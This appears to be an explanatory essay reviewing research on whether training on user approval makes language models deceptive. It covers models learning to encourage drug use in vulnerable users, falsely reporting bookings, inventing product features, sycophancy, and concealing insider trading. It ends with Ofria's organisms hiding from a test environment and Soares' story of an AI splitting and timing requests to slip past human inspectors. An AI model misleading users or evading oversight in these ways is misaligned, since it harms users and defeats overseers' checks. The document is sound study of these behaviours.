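#### Targeting a small minority

Williams and colleagues thought it unrealistic that every user of a therapy chatbot would reward encouragement to take drugs, so they repeated that part of the experiment with a mixture of users. Some had background descriptions suggesting they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and these users rewarded harmful encouragement. The rest seemed independent and didn't reward it. Even when only 2% of users were gullible or dependent, the model learned to give them harmful encouragement while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

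The earlier reweighting formula shows how a small minority of users can teach a model to encourage harm. Suppose the model encourages harm in 1% of its answers before training. The vulnerable 2% of users give encouragement a reward of 1 and caution a reward of 0, and everyone else does the reverse. If the prompt doesn't reveal which kind of user is asking, encouragement earns 0.02 on average and caution earns 0.98, so encouragement almost disappears. But if the prompt reveals it, the formula applies separately to the vulnerable users' prompts. At $\beta = 4$, the odds of encouragement in those conversations are multiplied by $e^4 \approx 55$, and its share rises from 1% to about 36%. The result would be the same if these users were half the population.

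A network uses the same parameters to answer all users, so a small group could have had too little influence to matter. In the experiment, 2% of users was enough for this model. The effect also persisted when the descriptions of the two groups differed in some way other than gullibility.

#### Attempts to prevent it

Williams and colleagues tried to reduce harmful behaviour by mixing two public safety datasets into every round of training. Harmful behaviour fell only a little, even when these datasets supplied 75% of the training data. However, the model's scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity improved, which made it look safer than it was. One plausible explanation is that the model learned from the safety data how to answer prompts like those in the datasets, while the simulated users kept rewarding harm in their own conversations.

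The researchers also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove conversations it judged harmful before each update. This worked better in some settings. In the booking task, the filter stopped the model from lying about the booking, but training then favoured a subtler way of avoiding bad feedback: steering the user away from the trip, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

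The researchers chose what the simulated users would reward, and they acknowledge that the advice setting is unrealistic. The experiment therefore shows the effect of training on such feedback, but not how many people would give it. They reply that a small minority is enough, and the 2% result supports this, at least for the therapy chats.

### Competing for customers and voters

An audience can also reward a model by buying, voting or clicking. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two open-weight models, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, each with about 8 billion parameters, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Each text had to be based on a real product description, candidate biography or news article. The model wrote two versions of each text, and 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, each chose the one they preferred. Training then made the majority's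 choice more probable. In a second variant, the model also learned to predict the reasons the simulated audience gave.

GPT-4o then checked the texts for misrepresentation and disinformation. The table gives the results for the second variant. The win rate is how often the audience preferred the trained model's text to the original model's, so 50% would mean no improvement.

| Task | Model | Win rate after training | Texts flagged as misleading |
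|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% → 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% → 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% → 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% → 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% → 5.53% |

In five of the six cases, misleading texts became more common, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. In the sixth, Llama's social media posts became more popular and less misleading.

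People often quote the more dramatic figures in this study's abstract, but they need careful reading. The 188.6% increase in disinformation on social media is Qwen's rise from 1.66% to 4.79%. The abstract also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these come from different training methods. The method that produced the 6.3% gain raised misrepresentation by only 5.7%, from 2.28% to 2.41% of pitches. The election figures pair one model's gain in votes with the other model's disinformation.

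El and Zou call the result a bargain, in which a model becomes more successful but less honest. Unless GPT-4o missed most of the false claims, however, the extra ones can explain only a small part of the gain in sales. In the table, Llama's share of misleading pitches rose by about 0.3 percentage points, while its win rate rose by 5.9. Even if each extra misleading pitch had turned a certain loss into a certain sale, together they would have added only 0.3 points to the win rate. Under the simpler training method, Qwen's misleading pitches rose from 0.91% to 1.43% while its win rate hardly moved, so misrepresentation can also increase without much gain in sales.

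Two of the paper's examples suggest that the audience may have preferred specific details. The original model's pitch for a watch case didn't mention the material, while a trained version described "soft and flexible silicone", which isn't in the product description. In a post about a bombing, the original model gave no death toll, and a trained version gave 80 where the article had at least 78. A toll of 80 is very unlikely to have attracted more readers than 78 would have. If the audience preferred detail, many of the falsehoods are a side effect of a style that people like, because a model that supplies more details will get more of them wrong. The silicone example is more ambiguous, because the false claim might itself help sell the case.

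In El and Zou's one check with real people, participants chose the trained Llama's sales text over the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). The trained model's texts therefore appealed to real people as well as simulated customers, but the check doesn't show that false claims made them appealing.

### Training on real users' reactions

Meta has tested this kind of training with its own users. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict whether a reply from the Meta AI chatbot would get a "Love" reaction, a heart that users gave to about 0.1% of messages. They then trained versions of the chatbot on this reward together with rewards for helpfulness and safety, giving the "Love" reward a different weight in each version, and compared the versions on at least a million live prompts each.

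The version with the most weight on Love got 28% more hearts, raising the share of messages that received one from about 0.10% to 0.13%. Its average score from the helpfulness reward model fell by 16%. It also said "bye" in 2.8% of its replies, up from 0.7%, and sometimes kept saying goodbye to users who had not finished. Users often give a heart at the end of a friendly conversation, so goodbyes were correlated with hearts in the training data.

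This training selected mostly for warmth. The replies became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, and the largest gains in hearts came in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Han and colleagues found that their reward model was poor at distinguishing factual replies from non-factual ones, so it could do little to favour or penalize a false reply relative to a true one in the same tone. They don't report whether the chatbot's factual accuracy changed.

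*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that models became less reliable and more sycophantic after training on replies rewritten to sound more caring, even though the rewriting instructions said to keep every factual detail unchanged. Nobody rewarded these models for convincing anyone, so the new errors cannot have spread because they misled people. But the instructions also asked for replies that validated the user's feelings, and a model might easily extend that habit to the user's beliefs.

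A later Meta project was more cautious. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model for the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward came from trained annotators. The team also built models that predicted users' reactions, but concluded that these were unsuitable as a direct reward for reinforcement learning. Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when flattery is common, and the team linked this to ChatGPT's sycophancy problem. Users also seldom rewarded clarifying questions, so the predictions favoured long answers instead.

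Meta's team had also found that too much optimization could reduce engagement. A reward model trained on user traffic scored the twelfth version's replies higher than the previous version's about 71% of the time, but in live tests one of the two main measures of engagement barely changed and the other fell by 2.9%. The team now selects for users' approval more weakly, using the predicted reactions only as an extra score when it ranks candidate replies, the best of which become training examples.

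### Do users prefer answers that mislead them?

Whether training on approval favours misleading answers depends on what users approve of. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automated tools that kept conversations private to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. In some, Claude endorsed elaborate stories of persecution with words such as "CONFIRMED". Fewer than one in a thousand conversations had severe potential to distort beliefs.

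In a separate set of conversations with user feedback, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got thumbs-up reactions at an above-average rate. This is worrying, but it doesn't quite show what training would do, because training compares different answers to the same prompt and this result compares different conversations. People who discuss their relationships may just give more thumbs-ups than people who are fixing a spreadsheet, whatever the chatbot tells them. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which is a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Given a choice of replies to invented prompts, it sometimes preferred the one with more potential for distortion. That comparison is closer to what happens in training, although a model rather than users rated the replies.

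*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) offers more direct evidence from people, comparing their reactions to sycophantic and other replies about the same set of personal conflicts. On the rating scale, sycophantic replies left people about 2.1 points more convinced that they were in the right and about 1.3 points less willing to repair the damage. People still rated these replies 0.6 points higher for quality and were more likely to say they would come back. Training on such ratings would make sycophantic replies more common. However, people may have liked the replies for being supportive, and the change in their beliefs may have contributed nothing to the ratings.

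Some users want validation and know that they are getting it, so they reward sycophancy without being deceived by it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined users' online discussions of ChatGPT. About 9% of the discussions expressed serious concerns, such as the risk that the chatbot would validate harmful thoughts. Other users valued its support, and one post credited it with improving a woman's mental health.

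People sometimes prefer the less agreeable chatbot. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices worked on problems with a highly sycophantic chatbot and a less sycophantic one. They rated the less sycophantic one higher for offering alternative ideas and felt they had improved more with it. This suggests that approval may be a better guide when users have a task that can go visibly wrong. But some participants blamed themselves for the sycophantic chatbot's failings. One thought they had done worse because they had asked uninformed questions, and another thought the chatbot had offered no alternatives because their questions weren't open-ended enough. Users who blame themselves for a bad answer have little reason to give it a thumbs-down.

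## Does the trained model represent that it is misleading anyone?

Suppose a shopping assistant tells a customer that a television has an OLED screen when it doesn't. Training on customers' approval could have made that answer common whatever was going on inside the model, because the reward depended only on how customers reacted. Knowing how the answer became common therefore doesn't tell us what the model represents when it gives it. There are at least four possibilities:

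- *The model lacks the truth.* Neither its input nor anything it has learned settles what kind of screen the television has, and it answers yes anyway.
- *It holds the falsehood as true.* It may have learned a wrong specification from its training text.
- *It is indifferent to the truth.* It would have answered yes whatever the specification was.
- *It has the truth and says otherwise.* It represents the screen as not being OLED while telling the customer that it is.

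These can overlap. A seller who says a screen is OLED may know that it isn't and also be indifferent to the truth, because they would have said the same thing either way.

Whether the model represents an intent to mislead is a separate question from whether it represents the truth about the television, because intent concerns what the customer will believe. A model that doesn't represent the truth could still represent that it is about to convince somebody, like the man in Thomas Carson's example who has no idea whether the bridge is safe. A model can also represent a sentence as false without representing anyone who might believe it. Intent to mislead about the screen seems ruled out only if the model represents the false claim as true.

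### Telling the possibilities apart

The easiest test is to ask the model the same question many times in a neutral setting, where no listener would favor a particular answer. If its answers vary, it probably doesn't represent the truth, and if it keeps repeating the falsehood, it may represent the falsehood as true. Researchers can test for indifference to the truth by changing the fact in the model's input and checking whether its claim changes too. They can test whether the audience matters by keeping the fact fixed and changing what the listener already knows, or whether anyone will see the answer.

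Training can make the neutral question uninformative, since the model may have learned to give the false answer there too. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, consider a model that developers have fine-tuned to claim the sky is green. The model might still believe otherwise, might have come to believe the claim, or might have learned to repeat it without holding any belief about it. They examined seven families of open-weight models that other researchers had trained to hide something, and found only limited evidence that these models held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about.

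They therefore trained new models and looked for the hidden belief in unrelated tasks. One of these models acts on a belief that the user is female. It writes "je suis allée", with the feminine ending, when asked to translate a sentence about going to the bakery into French, but replies that it has no information when asked directly whether the user is male or female. In its written reasoning, it states both times that the user is female.

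That is good evidence that the model has a belief and denies it. But as Cooney and colleagues point out, the method is circular. Showing that a model secretly believes something is already a kind of lie detection, so researchers can only build test cases from lies that show up in some task. A model whose belief never showed up in any task would look the same as a model without the belief.

### Giving in when unsure

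Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, used repeated questioning to separate models that lack an answer from models that abandon one. They asked seven models each multiple-choice question 50 or 100 times and counted a model as certain if it always chose the same option. They then had a user suggest a new, wrong option and recorded how often the model switched.

On economics questions, the models switched 10.1% of the time on average when they had been certain and 37.6% when they hadn't. For Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 7.0% and 77.2%. The difference was smaller on medical diagnosis, at 29.0% and 39.6% on average, and for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 it was only 1.5 percentage points (16.6% and 18.1%).

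Some, but not most, of what looks like flattery is a model with no firm answer accepting the one it is offered. Excluding every uncertain case lowers the average switching rate on diagnosis only from 31.3% to 29.0%, because the models were usually certain and often switched anyway.

Guo and colleagues call it "pure sycophancy" when a model switches away from an answer it was certain of, and they attribute this to training. That seems premature, because they counted switches whether or not the first answer was right, so some models were certain of a wrong answer. A certain model might also switch because it takes the user's suggestion as evidence, rather than to please anyone.

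### Claims that stop following the facts

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used the word "bullshit" for speech produced with indifference to whether it is true, unlike lying, which requires the speaker to keep track of the truth in order to avoid it. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) turned this idea into a measurement of language models.

Their index compares two numbers for each statement. The first, $p$, is the model's internal confidence that the statement is true, which they estimate by putting the statement to the model as a multiple-choice question and reading off the probability of the first word of its answer. The second, $y$, is 1 if the model claims to the user that the statement is true and 0 if it claims that it is false. The index is

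$$\text{BI} = 1 - |r(p, y)|$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the two over many statements. If the model claims exactly what it is confident of, $r$ is 1 and the index is 0. If it systematically claims the opposite, $r$ is −1 and the index is again 0, because a consistent liar's claims also depend on the truth. An index near 1 means that the claims have little to do with the confidence.

The experiment used a simulated shop. A customer asked for a product with some feature, such as an OLED screen, and could see only the prices. The assistant could also see the specifications. For the cheapest product, the researchers listed the feature as present, listed it as absent, or did not mention it. They tested Llama models with 7 and 8 billion parameters before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. The table shows how often the 8-billion-parameter model claimed that the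 product had the feature.

| Specification | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not stated | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The index rose by 0.285. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had become uncommitted to reporting the truth rather than confused about it.

The table seems to show more than one of the four possibilities. When the specification was missing, the model didn't have the truth and usually made a positive claim anyway. When the specification said the feature was absent, the model had the truth in its input. The model also wasn't wholly indifferent to the truth after training, since it still claimed the feature about 30 points more often when the product had it than when it didn't, compared with about 76 points before training.

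A high index also doesn't show that the model has lost track of the truth. Suppose an assistant knows exactly which 50 of 100 televisions have OLED screens, and says yes for all 50 and for 45 of the others. The correlation is then about 0.23 and the index about 0.77, which looks like indifference. Yet in 45 cases the assistant knew the screen wasn't OLED and said it was. The index measures how far the claims depend on the model's confidence, so a model that says yes nearly every time will score high however much it knows.

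The confidence figure is also somewhat doubtful because it comes from the same model's answer to a differently worded question. RLHF could have changed how the model answers that question too.

Liang and colleagues also used an OpenAI model to label answers for four kinds of misleading talk. All four became more common after RLHF, in the shop and on two other sets of prompts.

| Kind of talk | Shop | 100 assistant roles | Political questions |
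|---|---|---|---|
| Paltering (true statements that leave a false impression) | +57.8% | +7.9% | +4.1% |
| Unverified claims | +55.6% | +9.4% | +4.2% |
| Empty rhetoric | +39.8% | +9.4% | +6.1% |
| Weasel words (vague qualifiers that avoid a firm claim) | +26.8% | +9.9% | +9.8% |

The increases were far larger in the shop, the kind of situation these models had trained on. Paltering also became more harmful there. It harmed customers about as much as unverified claims did before RLHF, and considerably more afterwards.

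The paper defines paltering as presenting true statements "intended to mislead", but the labelling model saw only the text. Nobody can tell from a sales pitch that mentions a fund's strong returns and leaves out its risks whether the omission was intended to mislead. People also didn't agree well about these labels, although the labelling model matched the majority's view 70–90% of the time. Paltering sounds like the most calculating of the four because a person who does it has to pick out the truths that will mislead, but a model need not represent what its omissions do to anyone. If customers reward good news and dislike bad news, training will favour answers that leave out the bad news.

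### Agreeing with an error the model has registered

When a model agrees with a mistaken user, its behaviour alone doesn't show whether it has noticed the mistake. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, investigated this by studying attention heads in twelve open-weight models. Attention heads are components that carry information from earlier words in a text to later ones, and a language model has from a few hundred to thousands of them, depending on its size.

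1. Pandey gave each model pairs of prompts in which a user states an answer to a trivia question and asks "Am I correct?" In one prompt of the pair the user is right, and in the other the user is wrong.
2. For each head, Pandey measured how much its average output differed between the two cases, and ranked the heads by the size of this difference.
3. Pandey made a second ranking in the same way, using different trivia questions and prompts that simply ask whether a statement is true or false.
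4. The next step was to count how many heads were near the top of both rankings.
5. Finally, Pandey interfered with the shared heads to see whether the model's behaviour changed.

In Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model with 208 attention heads, the two rankings shared 13 of their top 15 heads, compared with about one expected by chance. Across the twelve models, the overlap ranged from 40% to 87%. So the heads that respond to a user's mistake are largely the same ones that respond to any false statement.

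Switching off the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised the model's rate of agreement with mistaken users from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy at judging statements barely changed (69% to 70%). Pandey concludes that these heads control whether the model defers to the user rather than what it knows.

Preference training doesn't seem to have created this arrangement. In a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model without such training, 7 of the top 15 heads were already shared, about ten times what chance would give. Two releases of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama, 3.1 and 3.3, have the same base model and differ only in later training. Llama 3.1 agreed with mistaken users 39% of the time and Llama 3.3 only 3.5%, but the number of shared heads barely changed, from 57 of the top 72 to 51.

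Pandey describes the newer training as masking the circuit without removing it, which makes the result sound more sinister than it is. If the shared heads help the model detect errors, training should preserve them. When Pandey deleted the signal that distinguishes mistaken users from correct ones, agreement rose by 10.5 points in Llama 3.1 and by 27 points in Llama 3.3. A natural reading is that the newer model had learned to act on the signal.

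The paper's title is also stronger than its evidence in a few ways:

- The task that Pandey calls "factual lying" asks the model to judge statements, and involves no lie. When Pandey did tell seven models to lie, the overlap with the sycophancy ranking was smaller in most of them, between 25% and 74% of the top heads. Pandey says that "lying" in the paper refers only to an internal signal that separates true from false, and not to intent.
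- The head rankings average over all mistaken users, including those the model corrected. In Gemma-2-2B that was most of them, so the signal could be weaker in the cases where the model gave in. Qwen3-8B is more convincing here. It agreed with mistaken users every time, and yet a probe trained on its activations in such conversations could also separate true statements from false ones fairly well.
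- Interfering with the heads doesn't always have the same effect. Switching them off in Qwen3-8B made it agree less, by 61 points. In Llama 3.1 70B, a milder intervention on the heads made no clear difference.

Even if these models register the error, that isn't the same as representing an intent to mislead. Pandey's signal represents that the user is already wrong, not that the answer will mislead anyone. In Gemma-2-2B, it also works against the misleading answer, because the model agreed with the user more once the signal was removed. This is more like half noticing a friend's mistake and letting it pass than setting out to fool the friend.

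### Persuaded or eager to please?

There is another way to describe a model that registers an error and then agrees with it. The user's statement may have persuaded it. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that models give in to users largely because they treat whatever appears in a prompt as evidence, and give a user's bare assertion too much weight. (Shapira was also the first author of the earlier paper on how RLHF amplifies sycophancy, which puts more emphasis on approval.)

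One study tested four recent models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, on questions the models normally answered correctly. Each question included an added sentence backing a particular wrong option, and the study varied the sentence's supposed source. The models followed a professor or a textbook much more often than they followed the user. When the user backed one wrong answer and an apparently reliable source backed another, the models that changed their answer usually chose the source's. A model that aimed only to please the user would presumably have chosen the user's. The user did have slightly more influence than an unnamed friend, so it made some difference who was asking.

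The more direct test varied whether the user would see the model's answer. In one condition, the prompt told the model that the user would see its answer and could reply. In the other, it said that only a private grader would see the answer. The user's false belief moved the models towards the wrong answer by a similar amount in both conditions. The models understood who would see their answers, because they could answer questions about this and took it into account in a side decision where the best choice depended on it.

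This is fairly strong evidence against the model representing an aim of pleasing or misleading this particular user. If the model agreed in order to influence the user's beliefs, it should agree less when the user will never read the answer. However, the prompts in both conditions also told the model that only factual correctness counted towards its score, which may have removed any reason to please the user even when the user would read the answer.

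The result is also little evidence of how the habit arose. If raters rewarded agreement during training, the model could have acquired a tendency to agree whether or not anyone is there to approve, much as a snake that plays dead for a predator may also play dead for a rubber boot. On a selected-effect account, misleading might even be the function of that tendency, even if the model had no representation of an audience.

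Shapira, Cheng and Orgad also looked inside two open-weight models. Setting 1,000 of a model's billions of weights to zero reduced its agreement with mistaken users and left its general abilities mostly intact, but also made it slower to accept corrections from reliable sources. They found no consistent evidence that other kinds of sycophancy, such as excessive praise for a user's work, share this mechanism. The effect of zeroing these weights fits with Pandey's finding, because a model could register that a claim conflicts with what it learned in training and still give more weight to what the user says. It is hard to say whether the model then "knows" the claim is false.

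### Does it matter what the listener knows?

The experiments so far mostly concern the model's relation to the truth. Shkolnikov, an independent researcher whose work is a single preprint, tried to test its relation to the listener. The coin-flipping machine described earlier shows why this is necessary, since its output can look like concealment when nothing in it conceals. Shkolnikov lists four mistakes that people make when they infer a deceptive mechanism from an output like that:

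- *Deferred commitment* is taking a later report as proof of an earlier hidden choice. When Shkolnikov asked two models to choose secretly from ten options, their later answers were spread across all ten. Every run had the same text up to that point and therefore the same internal state, so there was no particular choice for the model to be hiding.
- *Selection misattribution* is taking an output as proof of what the model preferred. A language model gives each possible answer a probability, and software then draws one. In a test with an equipment log, the draw sometimes produced a false answer even though the model had given the true one a higher probability.
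- *Utility misattribution* is assuming that a model prefers a falsehood because of what it gains by misleading someone. The model may simply be bad at the task.
- *Emergence misattribution* is assuming that the model came up with the deceptive strategy, when the prompt or the training data may have supplied it.

Shkolnikov compared the probabilities of the truthful and the concealing answer instead of counting sampled outputs, to avoid the mistake about selection. The main experiment used Google's Gemma 4 26B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 27B in a story about insider trading. An automated trader called Alpha receives a confidential tip about a merger and trades on it, and a manager called Amy then asks whether it knew about the merger. In one version of the prompt, Amy has no information beyond Alpha's report, and in the other she has already seen the tip. Alpha's gains are the same whatever it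 reports.

Gemma's preference for concealing the tip was 33 percentage points higher when Amy didn't already know it, and Qwen's was 13 points higher. This is the sort of result we would expect if the models represented an intent to mislead, since there is no point in concealing something from a person who knows it. The coins would have come up the same whether or not Amy knew.

But the size of the effect depended heavily on how Amy worded the question. When the concealing answer was "no", as with "Did non-public information reach you before the announcement?", the effect was 59 points in Gemma and 25 in Qwen. When the concealing answer was "yes", as when she asked whether the merger was unknown to Alpha until the announcement, the effect was 8 points in Gemma and 1 in Qwen. Either answer would mislead Amy equally well, so a model that was tracking only her beliefs should have shown a similar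 effect for both wordings.

Part of the effect may also have a simpler explanation. The prompt in which Amy knows about the tip also states that Alpha heard about the merger before it was public. This is the truthful answer, and having it in the prompt could make the model more likely to give it. Shkolnikov's follow-up varied how complete Amy's own records were, but it did not establish that a change in what Amy would believe produced the effect.

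Shkolnikov also tested whether the models concealed the tip for the sake of the gains, but the result was inconclusive because the models did too badly on check questions about what each kind of report would cost. An exploratory comparison suggests they did not. Telling the model that Alpha's objective was to maximize returns made concealment somewhat more likely even when concealment would forfeit the gains. The models may have been secretive as part of playing a trader, without calculating the profit.

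### Where the strategy came from

Shkolnikov's last experiment tested whether the models would come up with concealment on their own. One prompt gave only Alpha's role. A second added the objective of keeping the gains and explained that naming a non-public source would forfeit them. A third also spelled out the tactic of presenting the trade to Amy as the result of public analysis. Spelling out the tactic raised the preference for concealment by another 48 points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen, whereas the second and third prompts should have had about the same effect if the models could work out the tactic from the objective. A large gap remained when the models could reason before answering.

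So an objective is not as good as an instruction. But this doesn't show where concealment came from when the prompt did not spell it out. Both models had read a great deal of text, surely including stories of people hiding insider trades, and later training may have added more. A model that invents a strategy and a model that learned one from many stories could give the same probabilities to the same answers. Changing the prompt can't distinguish them, because the difference between them isn't in the prompt.

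Researchers can learn more by comparing versions of a model from different stages of its training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, did this for sycophancy in three models whose developers had published a version from each stage. Their three tests covered abandoning correct answers under pressure, echoing the user's opinions, and excessive validation in personal advice. Training on preferences raised sycophancy scores in only 4 of 9 comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points in those four. Most of the sycophancy was already there after the models had learned to imitate example answers. Even before that stage, the base models abandoned correct answers under pressure 59% to 78% of the time.

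So approval can't have been the main source of the habit in these models, at least not directly. It could have contributed indirectly if the people or chatbots that wrote the example answers had themselves learned to please. In the shop experiment, by contrast, RLHF itself made false claims far more common. The two results don't conflict, because they concern different models, rewards and behaviours, but for the same reason an explanation of one may not apply to the other.

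Even if we haven't identified where a model's misleading behavior came from, the model could still represent an intent to deceive. Someone who learned a confidence trick from a book still means to deceive when performing it. We need to consider separately what the behavior's origin and the model's representations imply about who the deceiver is.

### Why the answer has to come case by case

In Wen and colleagues' reading task, the policy had seen only about a tenth of the passage, so it usually had no way to work out the right answer and couldn't have been hiding it. The booking assistant in Williams and colleagues' experiment did have the truth available, because the error message was in its input when it reported a successful booking. But the false report alone doesn't show whether anything in the model represented the user's false belief.

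Training on ratings could lead a model to represent an intent to mislead, if tracking what people believe helped it earn approval. Explaining the misleading behaviour by training therefore doesn't show that the model has no such intent. It seems safe to doubt that a robot hand that learned to hover has one, but much less safe to doubt it of a language model, which has learned from a great deal of writing about what people know and don't know. Shkolnikov's results also give some reason to think that a listener's knowledge can affect what such a model reports. The absence of represented intent therefore has to be established for each model and behaviour, and anyone who asserts it should be able to point to a test, such as removing the audience, that could have shown otherwise.

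## Is the deceiver the training process, the model or the developer?

Training can make misleading answers common because they mislead, even if nothing in the model represents the people it misleads. Biologists similarly say that evolution "designed" an insect to look like a twig, although evolution has no plans. Whether it makes sense to say that training deceives depends partly on what biologists mean by "designed."

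### Evolution as a designer

Darwin often wrote about natural selection as if it were a person. *Natural selection according to Darwin* quotes the first edition of *On the Origin of Species*, in which selection is "daily and hourly scrutinising" every variation, rejecting the bad and preserving the good.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought this way of talking was partly right. Ants carry dead nestmates out of the nest, which keeps it clean, but they are only reacting to a chemical cue and have no concept of death or hygiene. *Nature's Mind* (2005), which gives this example, quotes Dennett on who recognizes the point of such behaviour: "Who else but Mother Nature herself? That is to say: nobody." Dennett calls such reasons free-floating rationales. They explain why a behaviour exists, although no one had them in mind. The free-floating rationale for the robot hand's hovering in front of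 the object was that raters would approve of how it looked.

In *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality*, Dennett (1993) accepts that selection has no foresight, since it can only filter the variants that turn up and nothing guarantees that a useful one will. But he thinks human designers differ from it only in degree. Some engineers adopt whatever solution occurs to them, and even brilliant ones may miss the best design. If Dennett is right, there is no sharp line between real purposes and those of evolution, and we shouldn't expect one between real deception and what training does.

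Other philosophers think the comparison with a mind goes too far. Explaining what people do usually takes both their desires and their beliefs, but von Bülow (2014), in *Natural Selection and Dennett's Stances*, argues that "Mother Nature's beliefs" don't help explain evolution, because she just does what she "desires". This is a bigger problem for deception than for design in general, since a deceiver normally believes one thing and leads the audience to believe another. We could describe training as desiring approval, because it makes highly rated answers more common, but no part of the update corresponds to a belief that the object is still on the table.

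The phrase "Mother Nature" also obscures a distinction that the philosopher Samir Okasha draws in *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018). Biologists sometimes treat an organism as an agent, as when they ask what a firefly gains by flashing, and sometimes treat selection itself as an agent that chooses among organisms. Okasha finds it easier to justify treating organisms as agents, provided their traits work together towards a single goal.

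People who write about AI sometimes treat the model as the agent ("The model is trying to please its raters") and sometimes treat selection as the agent ("training wants approval"). Okasha's condition is hard for language models to meet because their habits come from several sources. Yang and colleagues found that most of the sycophancy in the models they studied predated any preference training. If a model learned to agree by imitating people and learned to sound confident from ratings, the two habits may not serve a single goal.

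### Correct or convincing?

The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that selection cannot favour one trait over another if the two always occur together. Suppose a frog snaps at small dark moving things, and all such things in its pond are flies. Every frog that snapped at flies also snapped at small dark moving things, so the two traits had the same effect on how many offspring it left. A designer could have intended one trait and not the other, but selection has no mind and so cannot intend either.

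The same problem arises in distinguishing "correct" from "convincing to raters". If raters caught every error, the convincing answers would be exactly the correct ones, and no one could tell from the ratings which property training had favoured.

A common reply to Fodor is to ask what would have happened if the traits had not occurred together. If the pond had been full of dark floating pellets, frogs that ate them would have starved, so catching food was the trait that helped frogs survive. Biologists can rarely run such an experiment, but a developer can. Raters will approve a wrong answer that looks right and reject a correct one that looks wrong, and the update depends only on their ratings. So training favours convincing answers, and it favours correct ones only to the extent that being correct makes them more convincing.

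This shows what the process selects for, but not what the model has learned. Langosco and colleagues trained a program to play CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the program ignored it and kept going right. "Go to the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward throughout training, so the reward could not determine which one the program would learn.

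A language model might have two habits, giving true answers and giving answers that raters will accept. If raters never make mistakes, both habits earn the same reward, and the earlier reweighting formula leaves their shares unchanged. But if raters' mistakes give the habit of giving acceptable answers an average advantage of 0.1 points, its share rises from 10% to 14% at $\beta = 4$ and to 86% at $\beta = 40$.

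Fodor's problem is therefore most troublesome when training seems to have gone well. A model that has a perfect record with careful raters might have learned either to tell the truth or to satisfy careful raters, and the difference would appear only with people who are easier to fool.

### The case for the training process

One argument for calling the training process the deceiver is that changing the reward removes the behaviour. OpenAI's researchers gave the robot's raters a better sense of depth, which removed the reward for hovering without the researchers having to find or delete anything inside the policy. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness, people's false positive rate rose much less.

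This argument isn't decisive, because changing the model can also remove the behaviour. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad made a model agree less with mistaken users by setting a few of its weights to zero. But if developers went on training the repaired model with the old reward, the behaviour would presumably return.

Best-of-N sampling gives a clearer argument. The model still writes persuasive wrong answers only occasionally, but users can see them most of the time because the selection step tends to pick them.

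A story about simulated organisms illustrates a similar point about evolution. In 2000, according to *Thoughts On (Solving) Deep Deception*, the computer scientist Charles Ofria was trying to stop such organisms from evolving to replicate faster. After each mutation, his software measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment and deleted it if it replicated faster than its parent. Organisms evolved that recognized the test environment and paused replication until they left it. When Ofria made the test harder to recognize, they began to speed up at random, so some of them passed.

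The post concludes that the organisms did no thinking about how to deceive Ofria, and that the deception was more "a property of the environment and its overseer". That seems right about intent, but the organisms that paused must have contained something that worked as a switch, and a person reading their code could in principle have found it. Organisms that sped up at random didn't need a switch.

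The solution also fits the view that the training process is the deceiver. According to a comment on the post, Ofria changed the normal environment so that it eliminated any organism that would have out-replicated its ancestors. Organisms then gained no advantage from behaving well only in the test.

Some contributors to AI safety forums generalize from examples like this and say that deception is behaviour that something has optimized for, not necessarily a property of the agent. Suppose a program that plays Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances, overestimates how likely it is to keep its promises. It promises not to attack and predicts that it won't, but later it does. If promises work better when the program predicts it will keep them, training could favour that prediction even though it is wrong. Someone who inspected the program's plans when it made the promise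 would find no plan to break it.

### Deep deceptiveness

In *Deep Deceptiveness*, Soares (2023) takes this idea further, arguing that an AI can deceive without having any special deceptive property. If deceiving its operators would help it reach its objectives, a general ability to exploit useful facts may be enough.

Soares illustrates this with a story about an AI that sends instructions to a biology lab. Its developers have trained it against deceptive thoughts, so it can't think about avoiding inspection. Long sets of instructions come back late because human operators inspect them, and the AI can still treat that delay as an obstacle. It translates the problem into an abstract graph, like those it uses for strategy games, and searches for a solution. The solution is to wait for a particular weekday and send a dozen or so smaller requests first. Each step is a useful way of solving problems,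 but together they get the instructions past the operators.

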